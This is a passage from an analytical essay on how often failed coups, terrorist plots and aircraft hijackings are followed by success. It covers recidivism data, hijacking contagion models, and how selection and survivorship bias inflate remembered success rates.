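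Johnson and colleagues explain this as a race between the insurgents, whom they call the Red Queen after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place, and the army, whom they call the Blue King. Both sides keep adapting, and the insurgents' lead goes up or down one step at a time, like a running total of coin tosses. The typical size of that total after n tosses grows as n^0.5. If a bigger lead means more frequent killings, the intervals between them should shrink as n^(−0.5), an exponent near the middle of the range they found.

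These intervals separate successful attacks, so they are poor evidence about what follows a failure. Johnson and colleagues left out attacks that killed no soldiers because these happened almost every day. They also could not measure about half of the provinces, where soldiers were killed on too few days. They interpret those as places where the army stayed ahead of the insurgents, but excluding them means the curves describe only provinces where the insurgents repeatedly succeeded. In the Iraqi provinces they did measure, the intervals began to lengthen again around the time of the American troop surge.

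Part of the link between b and the first interval could also be regression to the mean. A province whose first interval happened to be unusually long will probably have shorter ones afterwards, and one that began with two deadly days close together will probably have longer ones. Both patterns would fit the formula even without a race between the two sides.

Clauset and Gleditsch, whose own work on the subject came earlier, dispute the Red Queen explanation. In a draft of their article, *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), they offer a simpler one, that more fighters produce more frequent attacks. Johnson and colleagues had thought changes in the number of troops or insurgents an unlikely cause, because the numbers would have had to change in just the right way in each province. Counts of insurgents by province and month would help to settle this, since Clauset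 and Gleditsch's explanation requires the number of insurgents to have grown where the intervals between attacks shrank.

The two teams also disagree about why a few attacks are far deadlier than the rest. In *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism*, Johnson's team modelled an insurgency as a collection of units that merge and break up, with larger units killing more people. The model produces a power law in which the number of attacks with x deaths is proportional to x^(−2.5), so attacks that kill at least 100 people are about one thirty-second as common as those that kill at least ten. Clauset and Gleditsch find the same kind of curve but object to the explanation. If larger units kill more people, they argue, larger organisations should carry out deadlier attacks, and they find no sign of this in their data. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency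 of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) notes that many different mechanisms can produce a power law, so the shape of the curve does not show which explanation is right.

### Plots that never became attacks

All of these studies start from lists of attacks, which omit plots that the police stopped early. The lists therefore leave out some failures that came before a success, and probably more that were never followed by one, because arrests often remove the whole group.

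Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson have counted failed and foiled jihadist plots alongside completed attacks. Such a count gives the share of plots that end in an attack, but it does not by itself show how often a failure is followed by a success. Suppose 20 of 100 plots end in an attack, and people or groups with an earlier plot on the list carried out only 5 of those 20. One plot in five was completed, but at most 5 of the 80 failures, or about 6 per cent, led to a later attack by the same plotters (assuming each had failed only once before).

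Counts of plots also depend on how the police work. In some American cases, undercover agents supplied the plotters with a fake bomb, so the attack could not have killed anyone. Counting these cases as failures makes terrorists look less competent than they are, because the police controlled the plan from the start. Leaving these cases out may exclude people who would otherwise have found a real bomb. It is fairest to give the rate both with and without them.

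### Three plots against aircraft

Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the Yemen-based branch of al-Qaeda, tried three times between 2009 and 2012 to destroy aircraft bound for the United States. On 25 December 2009, one of its recruits tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit. It failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. In October 2010 the group sent two bombs from Yemen as air freight addressed to Chicago. Saudi intelligence warned other governments, and the authorities found the parcels in Britain and Dubai. In spring 2012 the group gave a new bomb to a man it had chosen to carry it onto an airliner, but he was an informant and handed it to intelligence services.

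A list of attacks would record this history differently from a list of plots. The attempts in 2009 and 2010 were under way when they failed, so they meet START's "out the door" test for attacks. The man with the bomb in 2012 never intended to use it, so that case is a foiled plot and probably would not appear on a list of attacks. If only aircraft targets count, the group's repeat rate within five years of the first failure is 100 per cent on either list. After the second failure, it is 100 per cent if plots are included and zero if they are not.

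None of these three plots destroyed an aircraft, so their eventual-success rate is zero by the ordinary meaning of success. But the group said in its English-language magazine that the second, the parcel operation, had cost $4,200, and it presented the expense of extra security around the world as a victory.

Yin and colleagues' method would not count these attempts as three failures by one group, because al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula was already killing people in Yemen in 2009. The time between its attempts on aircraft increased from ten months to about eighteen. Groups that never killed anyone show the same pattern, but two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and this group was killing people in other attacks throughout.

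The answer changes again if any deadly attack in the West counts as a success. In January 2015 two gunmen killed twelve people at the Paris office of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula claimed responsibility. By this definition, the group succeeded within five years of its failures in 2010 and 2012, but about two weeks too late to count as a success within five years of its 2009 failure.

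## Whether caught plotters try again and strangers imitate them

Chérif Kouachi, one of the two *Charlie Hebdo* gunmen, already had a terrorism conviction. French police arrested him in 2005, and in 2008 a court sentenced him for his part in a network that sent volunteers to fight in Iraq. The court did not send him back to prison because he had already spent 18 months there. Cases like his are rare. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) reports that most studies find that between 1 and 5 per cent of convicted terrorists commit another terrorist offence.

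The best evidence on whether strangers imitate an attack comes from aircraft hijackings around 1970, when successful hijackings seem to have led to further attempts and failed ones had no measurable effect.

### Second convictions

Vande Velde and Mine followed 407 people with terrorism convictions in Belgium's criminal register between 2006 and 2024. By November 2024, ten of them (2.5 per cent) had another terrorism conviction, and 76 (18.7 per cent) had a new conviction of any kind. More than half of the first new offences were traffic violations.

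An earlier round of the same research, which stopped in 2020, found much lower rates of 1.1 and 9.9 per cent. The increase does not mean that Belgian terrorists became more likely to reoffend, because the second round had four more years in which new offences could appear. It also left out 208 people convicted in their absence, because some of them have probably died or moved abroad, where the register wouldn't record their offences. If none of the 208 reoffended, including them would lower the terrorism rate from 2.5 to 1.6 per cent.

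Even the newer figures are probably too low. A new offence enters the register only after a trial, and none of the 80 people convicted in 2022 or later has a new offence on it yet. The register also doesn't show who was in prison. Vande Velde and Mine count from the date of conviction, and the median sentence for terrorism in Belgium is about five years, so many of the 407 spent little time free. If 60 of 100 convicted people spent a whole five-year window in prison and two of the other 40 reoffended, the rate would be 2 per cent of those convicted but 5 per cent of those who were free.

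Counting only convictions also misses people who die while reoffending. In November 2019 Usman Khan, who had been jailed in 2012 for planning terrorism, stabbed two people to death near London Bridge about a year after his release. In February 2020 Sudesh Amman began stabbing passers-by in south London ten days after leaving prison. Police killed both men at the scene, so neither was convicted again.

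Some researchers therefore count re-engagement, meaning any return to terrorism after a break, whether or not a court has ruled on it. *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* cites research by Thomas Renard, who found that less than 5 per cent of convicted terrorists in Belgium between 1990 and 2019 went back to terrorism. Of the 557 jihadists in his data, thirteen had convictions for two separate periods of terrorism, ten more had returned without a second conviction, and four cases were open to dispute. The rate is 2.3 per cent counting only repeat convictions and 4.8 per cent counting all 27 cases.

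The table compares these results with others. Omi Hodwitz compiled the American figures, and Fernando Reinares and two colleagues compiled the Spanish ones. Mary Beth Altier, Emma Boyle and John Horgan studied terrorists' autobiographies. The other figures come from governments or official records.

| People followed | What counted as a return | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, convicted 2001–2018 | New offence linked to terrorism, in or out of prison | 3 of 561 | 0.5% |
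| Northern Ireland, paramilitaries released in 1998 | Recall to custody over terrorism by 2011 | 10 of 453 | 2.2% |
| Belgium, convicted 2006–2024 | New terrorism conviction | 10 of 407 | 2.5% |
| England and Wales, released 2013–2019 | New terrorism conviction | 6 of 196 | 3% |
| Belgium, jihadists convicted 1990–2019 | New conviction, or known or disputed return | 27 of 557 | 4.8% |
| Spain, jihadists convicted or killed 2004–2018 | Return to terrorism, in or out of prison | 14 of 199 | 7% |
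| Former Guantánamo detainees, to January 2019 | Confirmed return | 124 of 729 | 17% |
| Former Guantánamo detainees, to January 2019 | Confirmed or suspected return | 224 of 729 | 31% |
| Authors of terrorist autobiographies | Return after leaving | 52 of 85 | 61% |

The studies' denominators differ as much as their definitions. Hodwitz's 561 people include some still in prison, and five of her nine reoffenders, counting any kind of offence, committed their new offences there. The Spanish total includes jihadists who died and could not have returned. An earlier British count by Andrew Silke, not in the table, found that none of more than 100 people released by early 2009 had been back in court for terrorism, but some had been free only a short time.

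### Why some rates are much higher

The rate of return in autobiographies, 61 per cent, is high mainly because leaders with long careers are more likely to publish a memoir than members who joined, left and stayed away. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 former terrorists return, a rate of 5 per cent. If 30 per cent of those who return write a book and only 1 per cent of the others do, 30 of the 49 authors (61 per cent) will have gone back. Altier and her colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they were mainly interested in why people return.

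The Guantánamo figures come from the US Director of National Intelligence and are the most disputed. They rest on intelligence assessments, not trials, so they can include people beyond the reach of any court, but also people a court would not convict. Including suspected cases nearly doubles the total. Most of the detainees had never been convicted, and the evidence of earlier involvement in terrorism was sometimes weak. A man who first joined an armed group after his detention would be counted as having returned to terrorism. The rate therefore can't be compared directly with reconviction rates in Europe.

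Israeli researchers found that 60 per cent of 1,557 offenders, most with links to Palestinian armed groups, were back in prison within five years. The study counted any return to prison, and its records did not clearly separate terrorists from other security offenders. It also took place during a continuing conflict, and released prisoners went home to the same organisations and grievances.

*The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* reports a finding by the Center for the Analysis of Terrorism in Paris that 60 per cent of those who left France to fight in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Iraq between 1986 and 2011 committed a new terrorist offence after coming home. These people had been dedicated enough to travel to a war, and the earliest of them had more than thirty years to reoffend. Many Belgian convicts, by contrast, had only given money or logistical help. The French figure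 may be a fair estimate for veteran fighters, but it isn't one for everyone convicted of terrorism.

Police surveillance can lower the measured rate by preventing some reoffending, or raise it by detecting offences that would have gone unnoticed. Vande Velde and Mine list surveillance, long sentences and court restrictions among the usual explanations for low rates, so a rate of 2 or 3 per cent describes people whom the authorities were holding or watching. The rate reflects the effects of punishment, as it does for plotters of failed coups.

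The risk seems to be highest soon after release. Among the 17 Belgians who returned to terrorism and whose release date is known, half did so within nine months, and only three after more than three years. This pattern may be partly an artefact, because researchers have had less time to observe late returns. The war in Syria also gave many of these Belgians an opportunity at the same time, and 24 of the 27 cases were linked to it.

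### From reoffending to another attack

Most convicted terrorists never attempted an attack, so their reoffending rate does not show how often failed attackers try again. In Belgian data on 557 jihadists, only about 2 per cent of first offences involved an attack or a plot. Most of the jihadists had gone to fight abroad or had supported a group. Of the 27 who returned to jihadist activity, 21 went to fight abroad or tried to, and none was part of a plot the second time.

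These percentages imply that about 13 of the 557 had plotted an attack as their first offence. Two of those 13, or about 15 per cent, would then have returned to terrorism in some form, and none would have plotted again. Thirteen people are too few to make either rate reliable.

Christopher Wright's American data address the question more directly. Of the 189 people he studied who were involved in jihadist plots against American targets between 1990 and 2019, two, or 1 per cent, took part in jihadist activities after their release. The percentage would be higher if it counted only people who had left prison. If 60 had been released, for example, it would be 3 per cent. Neither dataset is evidence that many caught plotters attack again, but neither includes many plotters who had been free for long.

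The lists also miss some of the most dangerous cases. Oussama Atar, whom investigators have described as the mastermind of the 2015 Paris attacks and the 2016 Brussels attacks, had been a prisoner in Iraq after his arrest there in 2005. He isn't in the Belgian data because no Belgian court had convicted him. Omitting one or two such people barely changes a rate based on hundreds, but it greatly affects an estimate of the harm that returners cause.

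### The hijacking wave

Hijackings are well suited to studying imitation because they were public, frequent and mostly carried out by people who didn't know each other. The economist William Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts eight hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, and 11 from 1973 to 1976, including failed attempts. Until 1972 most hijackers wanted to go to Cuba.

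Robert Holden's *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986) tested whether the American hijackings of 1968 to 1972 had encouraged one another. He used what statisticians call a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. A general form of such a model is

rate on day t = μ + the sum of m × g(t − tᵢ) over all earlier hijackings,

where tᵢ is the date of an earlier hijacking. The first term, μ, is the rate at which people would hijack aircraft without any example to follow. The curve g spreads the influence of each earlier hijacking over the days after it and then fades away. Its total is 1, so m is the average number of extra attempts that one hijacking produces. If m is zero, hijackings do not encourage others.

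Holden estimated the effect separately for successful and failed hijackings, for American and foreign ones, and for two motives. "Transportation" hijackers only wanted to reach a particular place, while "extortion" hijackers made other demands, usually for money. The first three rows below give his results as summarised in Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*. The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

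| | Transportation | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts after each success | 0.75 | 2 |
| Median delay before an extra attempt | 60 days | 44 days |
| Share of all attempts due to imitation | 53% | 85% |
| Implied share of attempts that succeeded | 71% | 43% |
| Implied extra attempts per attempt | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Implied length of a chain, including the first attempt | 2.1 | 6.7 |

If each success leads to 0.75 more attempts, and 53 of every 100 attempts arise in this way, about 71 of the 100 must have succeeded. An average attempt, successful or not, then leads directly to 0.53 others, which lead to more in turn. Counting the first attempt, the average chain contains 1/(1 − 0.53), or about 2.1 attempts, compared with 6.7 for extortion.

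If better security had halved the share of extortion hijackings that succeeded, each attempt would have led to about 0.43 others instead of 0.85, and the average chain would have fallen from 6.7 attempts to 1.7. The total number of attempts would have fallen by about three quarters, even if security had deterred no one who was acting without an example. This assumes that each success would still have inspired two attempts, which Holden's estimates do not establish.

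Holden found no measurable contagion from failed hijackings. Successful hijackings encouraged only attempts of the same type. American hijackings encouraged extortion hijackings in other countries, but hijackings abroad did not encourage American ones.

That last finding helps distinguish imitation from a common cause, such as careless airport security, that could also produce a run of hijackings. Lax security should have helped both types of hijacker, so it doesn't easily explain why hijackings of each type followed only successes of that type. But other causes could have affected only one type. Cuba's willingness to admit hijackers, for example, would have encouraged people who wanted to go there and made their hijackings more likely to succeed. Holden also studied the five years of the wave itself, when any contagion was probably strongest.

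The finding that failures had no effect is less certain than the finding that successes had one. If about 71 per cent of transportation hijackings succeeded, there were relatively few failures to study, and a small effect could have been missed.

### Seventy years of attempts

Dugan and colleagues collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003, and had enough detail to analyse 826, all before 1986. They expected attempts to become less frequent when hijackers were more likely to be caught or faced harsher punishment, and more frequent soon after other attempts, especially successful ones. They also expected security and punishment to affect terrorists less than other hijackers.

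They tested these ideas with a Cox model, a type of survival analysis that estimates how different conditions raise or lower a hazard. The survival time was the number of days from one hijacking attempt to the next on any flight in the relevant group.

The measure of recent success was the share of successes among each hijacking attempt and the two before it, divided by the time the three spanned. Three quick successes give a high score, and three failures give zero however close together they were. The hazard of a new attempt rose with this score across all flights, and in separate models of flights from outside the United States and of hijackings without a terrorist motive. The estimate for American flights was the same size but not statistically significant.

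The effect is statistically significant but small. The published formula and coefficient imply that three successes within 30 days would raise the hazard of another attempt by only 2 or 3 per cent compared with three failures over the same period.

Dugan and colleagues also conclude that a quick succession of hijacking attempts, regardless of success, made the next one less likely, but their table seems to show the opposite. The coefficient on the number of days since the previous attempt is −0.004, so a longer gap goes with a lower hazard of another attempt, about 11 per cent lower for each additional 30 days. Unless the table contains an error, attempts that came close together tended to be followed sooner by another, whether or not they had succeeded.

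This weakens the conclusion that only successes were contagious, but it doesn't prove that failures inspired imitators, because lasting conditions could have kept the rate high for several years. Holden's study remains the better evidence for a difference between success and failure, and the larger dataset adds only modest support.

The definition of success comes from the FAA, the American aviation authority. Hijackers succeeded if they took control, reached their destination by landing or by parachute, and did not immediately die or get arrested. The attacks of 11 September 2001 therefore count as failures, but would count as successes under START's more lenient test.

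### Terrorist hijackers

Among 123 terrorist hijackings in the data, recent successes had no detectable effect on the next attempt, with an estimated coefficient of zero to three decimal places. Terrorists had about 3.6 times the odds of success of other hijackers, so the lack of imitation wasn't due to a shortage of successes. A terrorist group may have its own reasons and timetable for an attack, while a lone hijacker who wants money may not think of hijacking until he reads about someone else doing it.

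The effect of security on terrorists is less clear. In early 1973 the United States introduced metal detectors and armed officers at passenger checkpoints, and signed an agreement with Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers. After these changes, the hazard of a new hijacking attempt was about 80 per cent lower for flights from American airports and 63 per cent lower for non-terrorist hijackings worldwide. The estimated hazard for terrorist hijackings fell by 47 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant.

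A 47 per cent estimate from 123 cases is weak evidence for Dugan and colleagues' claim that the policies had no impact on terrorist hijackings. They acknowledge that the difference between terrorists and others was too small to be conclusive. The three changes of 1973 came within weeks of one another, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

After Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, the hazard of hijackings to Cuba fell by about a third, and the chance that one would succeed fell from 86 to 50 per cent. Tighter screening began in January 1972 only for flights from the United States, but the hazard then fell for foreign flights and rose for American ones. Something else was probably changing at the same time.

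### Imitation or better odds?

Landes attributed the wave of hijackings to the hijackers' chances of getting away with it. American authorities caught 15 per cent of hijackers within a year in 1968, 60 per cent in 1972, and all of them from 1973 to 1976. Prison sentences also became longer. Hijackings were less frequent when arrest and prison were more likely and sentences were longer.

He also tested the popular idea that hijacking had been a worldwide fad, using the number of hijackings abroad to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that if there had been half as many foreign hijackings from 1968 to 1972, there would have been 15 to 19 per cent fewer American ones. Raising the average chance of arrest from 45 to 80 per cent would have cut American hijackings by 55 to 63 per cent. Higher arrest rates and longer sentences in the United States had no significant effect on hijackings abroad,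 as one would expect if American hijackings fell because of deterrence and not just because a fad ended.

This test doesn't rule out Holden's kind of imitation. He found that American hijackers copied other American hijackers but not foreign ones, so the number of foreign hijackings is a poor measure of imitation inside the United States. The two explanations also overlap, because periods with few arrests are largely periods with many successes, and those successes may have encouraged potential hijackers by showing that the odds were good. Holden's results don't show whether successful hijackings gave people the idea or convinced people who already had it that it would work.

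Parachute hijackings suggest that one success may strongly influence other hijackers. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper extorted $200,000 and jumped from an airliner, and nobody has found him. Seventeen others then demanded ransom and a parachute. Three died, and the authorities captured the other fourteen, five of them after they had jumped. By the end of 1972 the attempts had stopped, which Landes attributes to the poor odds. Airlines had also changed the rear doors to prevent jumps. If all seventeen were copying Cooper, his success influenced them more than the growing number of failures did for about a year.

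Landes estimated that without mandatory screening, and with the chance of arrest still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place. Some of that reduction may come from how the FAA counts hijackings. It includes only people who got past the security gates, so a man guards stopped at the metal detector with a gun would have been a failed hijacker in 1971 but is missing from the list in 1974. Screening may therefore have turned some attempts into foiled plots as well as discouraging others.

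### Beyond hijacking

Other researchers have used similar models for terrorism in general. *Dynamics of terrorism* (Hamilton and Hamilton, 1983) fitted contagion models to international terrorism in 16 countries between 1968 and 1978. It found some evidence that waves of attacks were easier to reverse in poorer, less democratic and less well-educated countries, where governments could repress them more easily. *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity* (2012) applied self-exciting models to attacks in Indonesia and Timor-Leste from 1994 to 2007.

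These models can describe how attacks cluster, but a single group can produce a cluster. Five bombings in a month by one group produce the same series of dates as five by groups that copy one another. Imitation was a more plausible explanation for the American wave of hijackings, because most of those hijackers acted alone or in small parties. Testing whether strangers imitate successful bombings more or less than failed ones would require a record of who carried out each attack and whether it worked.

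Hijacking was also unusually easy to copy. One person with a gun could do it, news reports explained the method, and the outcome was clear within a day. For years American policy was not to resist hijackers who wanted to go to Cuba, because resistance could get passengers killed. A coup is harder to copy because it requires the cooperation of other officers, which news of a successful coup abroad does not provide.

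In the West African count, too, another attempt was more likely after a successful coup than after a failed one. But those later attempts were in the same country and may have come from rivals or former partners of the new rulers. Such people would have had reasons to act even if they were not imitating anyone.

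## Why famous failures that led to success mislead

About three in ten failed coups in West Africa were followed by a successful one within five years, and most studies find that fewer than one convicted terrorist in twenty commits another terrorist offence. Those rates count every failure, whatever came of it. People who argue that a failed attempt is only a first attempt tend to start from a success they already know about. Four common examples, with the years of the failure and the later success, are Adolf Hitler (1923, 1933), Fidel Castro (1953, 1959), Hugo Chávez (1992, 1998) and the World Trade Center attacks (1993, 2001).

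### The four pairs

On 8 November 1923 Hitler burst into a Munich beer hall with armed followers and forced the three men who ran Bavaria to back a march on Berlin. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Beer Hall Putsch (Munich Putsch)*, the three denounced him once they got away, and the next day the police stopped his march through Munich. A court sentenced him to five years for high treason, but he was free by December 1924. He had concluded that he could not beat the army and police, so he took the Nazi Party into elections. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933, so he did not gain power through a second coup.

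Castro's case comes closest to a second attempt. He led an attack on the Moncada barracks in Santiago de Cuba in July 1953 and went to prison when it failed. President Fulgencio Batista freed him in an amnesty in 1955. Castro returned from Mexico with a small armed party in December 1956 and fought a guerrilla war until Batista fled on 1 January 1959. He used force for the same aim both times. But Castro never belonged to the army or the government, so a list of coups based on Powell and Thyne's definition would include neither event.

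Chávez was a lieutenant-colonel when he tried to overthrow President Carlos Andrés Pérez in February 1992. His men failed to capture Pérez, and a recorded appeal for a civilian uprising never reached the radio, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Venezuela's Chavez Era*. He surrendered and told the other rebels on television to stop, saying he had failed only "for now". Toro (2023) writes in *Date with history* that Chávez went from obscurity to global notoriety in a few hours. Other leaders of his movement attempted a second coup that November, while he was in prison, and the government crushed it, as EBSCO's *Hugo Chavez* recounts. He received a pardon after two years in prison and won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 per cent of the vote. The popular version of the story omits the November coup, which was the actual renewed attempt.

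Ramzi Yousef and his accomplices set off a bomb under the World Trade Center in February 1993, killing six people. Yousef told investigators he had meant to topple one tower into the other, according to the ABA Journal's *Feb. 26 1993 The World Trade Center Is Bombed*. The bombing failed by his own standard, but it counts as a success under START's rules because the bomb went off, and under Yin and colleagues' because it killed someone. Al-Qaeda's hijackers destroyed both towers in September 2001. The main link between the two attacks is Yousef's uncle Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the second. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* calls his part in the first a "cameo role" and mentions only one transfer of money from him, of $660.

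Yousef himself tried again in 1994, when he and Mohammed planned to blow up 12 American airliners over the Pacific within two days. The plan collapsed when Philippine authorities found his bomb workshop in Manila, and Pakistani police arrested him in February 1995. As in Venezuela, the next attempt by the same plotters failed, and most people have forgotten it.

The shortest of the four gaps between failure and success, Castro's, was almost five and a half years, and the longest, Hitler's, was more than nine. A five-year success rate would therefore count none of the four as successes. A ten-year rate would count all four only if success included an appointment, an election, a guerrilla victory and an attack by largely different people.

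### What memory does to a rate

Later success changes how people describe a failure. Smithsonian magazine's *Before He Rose to Power, Adolf Hitler Staged a Coup* calls the putsch a failure that "set the stage for Nazi Germany", and Sarah Pruitt, on the History channel's website, calls the 1993 bombing a "deadly dress rehearsal for 9/11". Nobody could have described either event that way at the time. People are also more likely to remember a failure if success followed it, which can severely distort estimates of the base rate.

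Suppose that a complete record holds 200 failed attempts, of which 20 led to a later success. The true rate of eventual success is 10 per cent. People remember 90 per cent of the failures that led to success, because the sequel made them interesting, but only 5 per cent of the other 180. They therefore remember 18 failures that led to success and 9 that did not. Anyone who estimates the rate from the remembered cases will get 18 out of 27, or 67 per cent, even if all 27 stories are accurate.

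The size of the distortion is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of failures that led to success divided by the number that did not. If people remember a share a of the first kind and a share b of the second, then

remembered odds = true odds × (a / b).

Here the true odds are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. The ratio a / b is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, so the remembered odds are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. Forgetting does no harm if people forget both kinds equally. The same ratio of 18 has these effects on other true rates:

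| True eventual-success rate | Rate among remembered cases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 89% |

The last row is close to the West African rate for coups. A reader who remembered history this way would think that success usually follows failure, whether the true rate was 10 per cent or 30 per cent.

Weimar Germany had many forgettable failures. According to the Holocaust Museum's account of Hitler's putsch, both left-wing and right-wing movements tried and failed to overthrow the republic in its early years. Wolfgang Kapp got much further in March 1920 than Hitler did in 1923, and his troops held Berlin for four days. Kapp died in 1922 without trying again, and few people outside Germany know his name.

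### Looking back from a success

Add five successes with no failure before them to the same invented record. There are now 25 successes, and 20 of them followed a failure, so the look-back rate is 80 per cent, while the eventual-success rate is still 10 per cent. If each success has at most one failure before it, then

look-back rate = eventual-success rate × (number of failures / number of successes).

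In the example, that is 10 per cent × 200/25, or 80 per cent. The look-back rate is the higher of the two whenever failures outnumber successes, and the gap widens as success becomes rarer. The West African count had almost as many successful coups as failed ones, so its two rates were almost equal. Far more terrorist plots fail than kill thousands of people, so nearly all of the few that succeed can follow an earlier failure even though hardly any failures lead to success.

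Some of those earlier failures will have no connection with the success. If a country has a 30 per cent chance of a failed attack each year, it has a 94 per cent chance of at least one in any eight-year period. A historian who looks for a failure in the eight years before a major attack will almost always find one, even if the two groups of plotters had never heard of each other.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

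Social scientists call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, or selection on the outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates it with a group of countries, two of which, A and B, have grown fast. Studying only A and B can show what they have in common, but not whether that common feature caused the growth, because the slow-growing countries may have it too.

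Geddes's main example is a theory that repressing workers helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while keeping their unions weak. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions that could strike legally) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or very severe violence against workers). Across this wider set of countries, repression explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in growth from 1960 to 1982, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly.

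Choosing a region did not solve the problem. Within East Asia, repression explained 56 per cent of the variation in growth, but growth there was so high that picking the region came close to picking cases by their outcome. The West African count has a similar weakness. It includes every country in the region regardless of how its coups ended, but its repeat rate may be higher than that of regions with fewer coups.

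Hitler, Castro and Chávez, who account for three of the four famous pairs, all left prison early. Caracas Chronicles' *Rafael Caldera and the Unclaimed Paternity of Chavismo* (2025) notes that people often blame Caldera, a former president, for releasing Chávez. Testing whether freeing plotters turns failures into successes would require a list of all the plotters whom governments released early, including those who did nothing more. Of the 453 Northern Irish paramilitaries released early under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, the authorities had recalled ten over terrorism by 2011. Those prisoners and their offences were of a different kind, but the figures give some idea of how many uneventful releases the famous cases leave out.

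Geddes also tested a theory of revolution, and her results give both a forward rate and a look-back rate. Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* argues from the histories of France, Russia and China that foreign military pressure can start a chain of events that ends in revolution. All three countries faced such pressure before their revolutions. Geddes examined nine Latin American countries that met the theory's other conditions, including self-governing villages and a rich class with its own land or mines. She counted every war in which one of them was defeated and either was invaded or lost territory, and allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

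Of the eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution, in 1952, so the forward rate is one in eight. The revolutions in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 did not follow such a defeat, so the look-back rate is one in three. Skocpol's own cases have a look-back rate of three in three and give no forward rate. Geddes does not claim to have refuted the theory, because her countries were not a random sample and her measure of pressure was crude, but she argues that a looser measure would mostly add countries that faced pressure and had no revolution.

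She still thinks studies of selected cases are good for working out how something happens, and the famous pairs can be useful in that way. Mohammed said the 1993 bombing taught him that bombs were unreliable and that he needed a new kind of attack, which shows that plotters can learn from failure. (He said this under interrogation, and the Commission could not question him or speak to his interrogators.) The pair cannot show how often this happens, or whether other plotters drew the same lesson and failed again. David Collier and James Mahoney warn in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias is a problem even for researchers who do not want to generalise beyond their own cases.

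### Sampling by outcome on purpose

Choosing cases by outcome can be sound if the researcher does it deliberately and corrects for it. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year. Only 1,042 of the records (0.34 per cent) were of pairs at war. Collecting detailed information on all the peaceful pairs would be expensive and add little, so King and Zeng recommend taking every war and a random sample of the peaceful records, usually no more than two to five times as many. Even at five times, the researcher would need only 6,252 records, about 2 per cent of the total. Their companion article, *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, lists coups as another rare event.

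Such a sample contains far too many wars, so the researcher has to correct for that, for example by weighting each record by its outcome's share of the whole population divided by its share of the sample. In the remembered-cases example, failures that led to success make up 10 per cent of the full record and 67 per cent of the remembered cases, so each counts as 0.10/0.667, or 0.15 of a case. Each failure that led to nothing counts as 0.90/0.333, or 2.7 cases. The 18 failures that led to success then add up to 2.7 cases and the other nine to 24.3, which restores the true rate of 10 per cent.

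King and Zeng's correction can't give the rate to somebody who has only the remembered cases, because it needs the true rate as an input. It is meant for finding out what makes a rare event more or less likely once the researcher knows how common the event is. Estimating the rate requires a full list of failures or a random sample from one.

The sample of cases without the event also has to be random. King and Zeng describe a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random selection of people who do not have the disease. The patients will differ from the others partly because they sought medical care and found the right specialist, which has nothing to do with the causes of cancer. Remembered failures are not a random sample either. The nine that had no sequel are likely to be the bloodiest ones, or those that foreign reporters happened to witness. Weighting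 them would correct the rate but not make them typical, so comparing them with the 18 famous pairs could still mislead.

### Persistence and survival

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, became interested in the subject at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell thought people would also need those qualities to "fail spectacularly". To lose a lot of other people's money, a founder has to persuade them to invest and keep going long enough to spend it.

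The same is true of plotters. Suppose 120 of the 200 in the invented record kept trying after their first failure, and all 20 winners were among them. Then only 17 per cent of those who persisted won, even though every winner had persisted. Tahar Zbiri was as persistent as anyone in the famous pairs. After his 1967 coup in Algeria failed, he organised several attempts to assassinate the president, but none succeeded and he ended up in Tunisia.

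Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that risky methods look better than they are because the organisations they ruin disappear. Suppose 50 armed groups gamble everything on spectacular attacks and 50 stay cautious. Half of the gamblers score 10 on a scale of achievement and half score 0, while every cautious group scores 5. Both methods average 5. If the groups that score 0 break up and are no longer observed, the remaining gamblers will average 10 and the cautious groups 5, so gambling will seem to double a group's achievements.

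Including every case that exists today does not remove survivorship bias. Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that studies covering every country can still be biased if the supposed cause also affects which countries survive.

Denrell adds that people call the same decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. "For now" became Chávez's most famous remark because he later won, and it would probably sound like an excuse if he had stayed in obscurity after his release.

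### Errors that make the rate too low

A count from a list of failures has errors of its own, and several of them make later success look rarer than it is.

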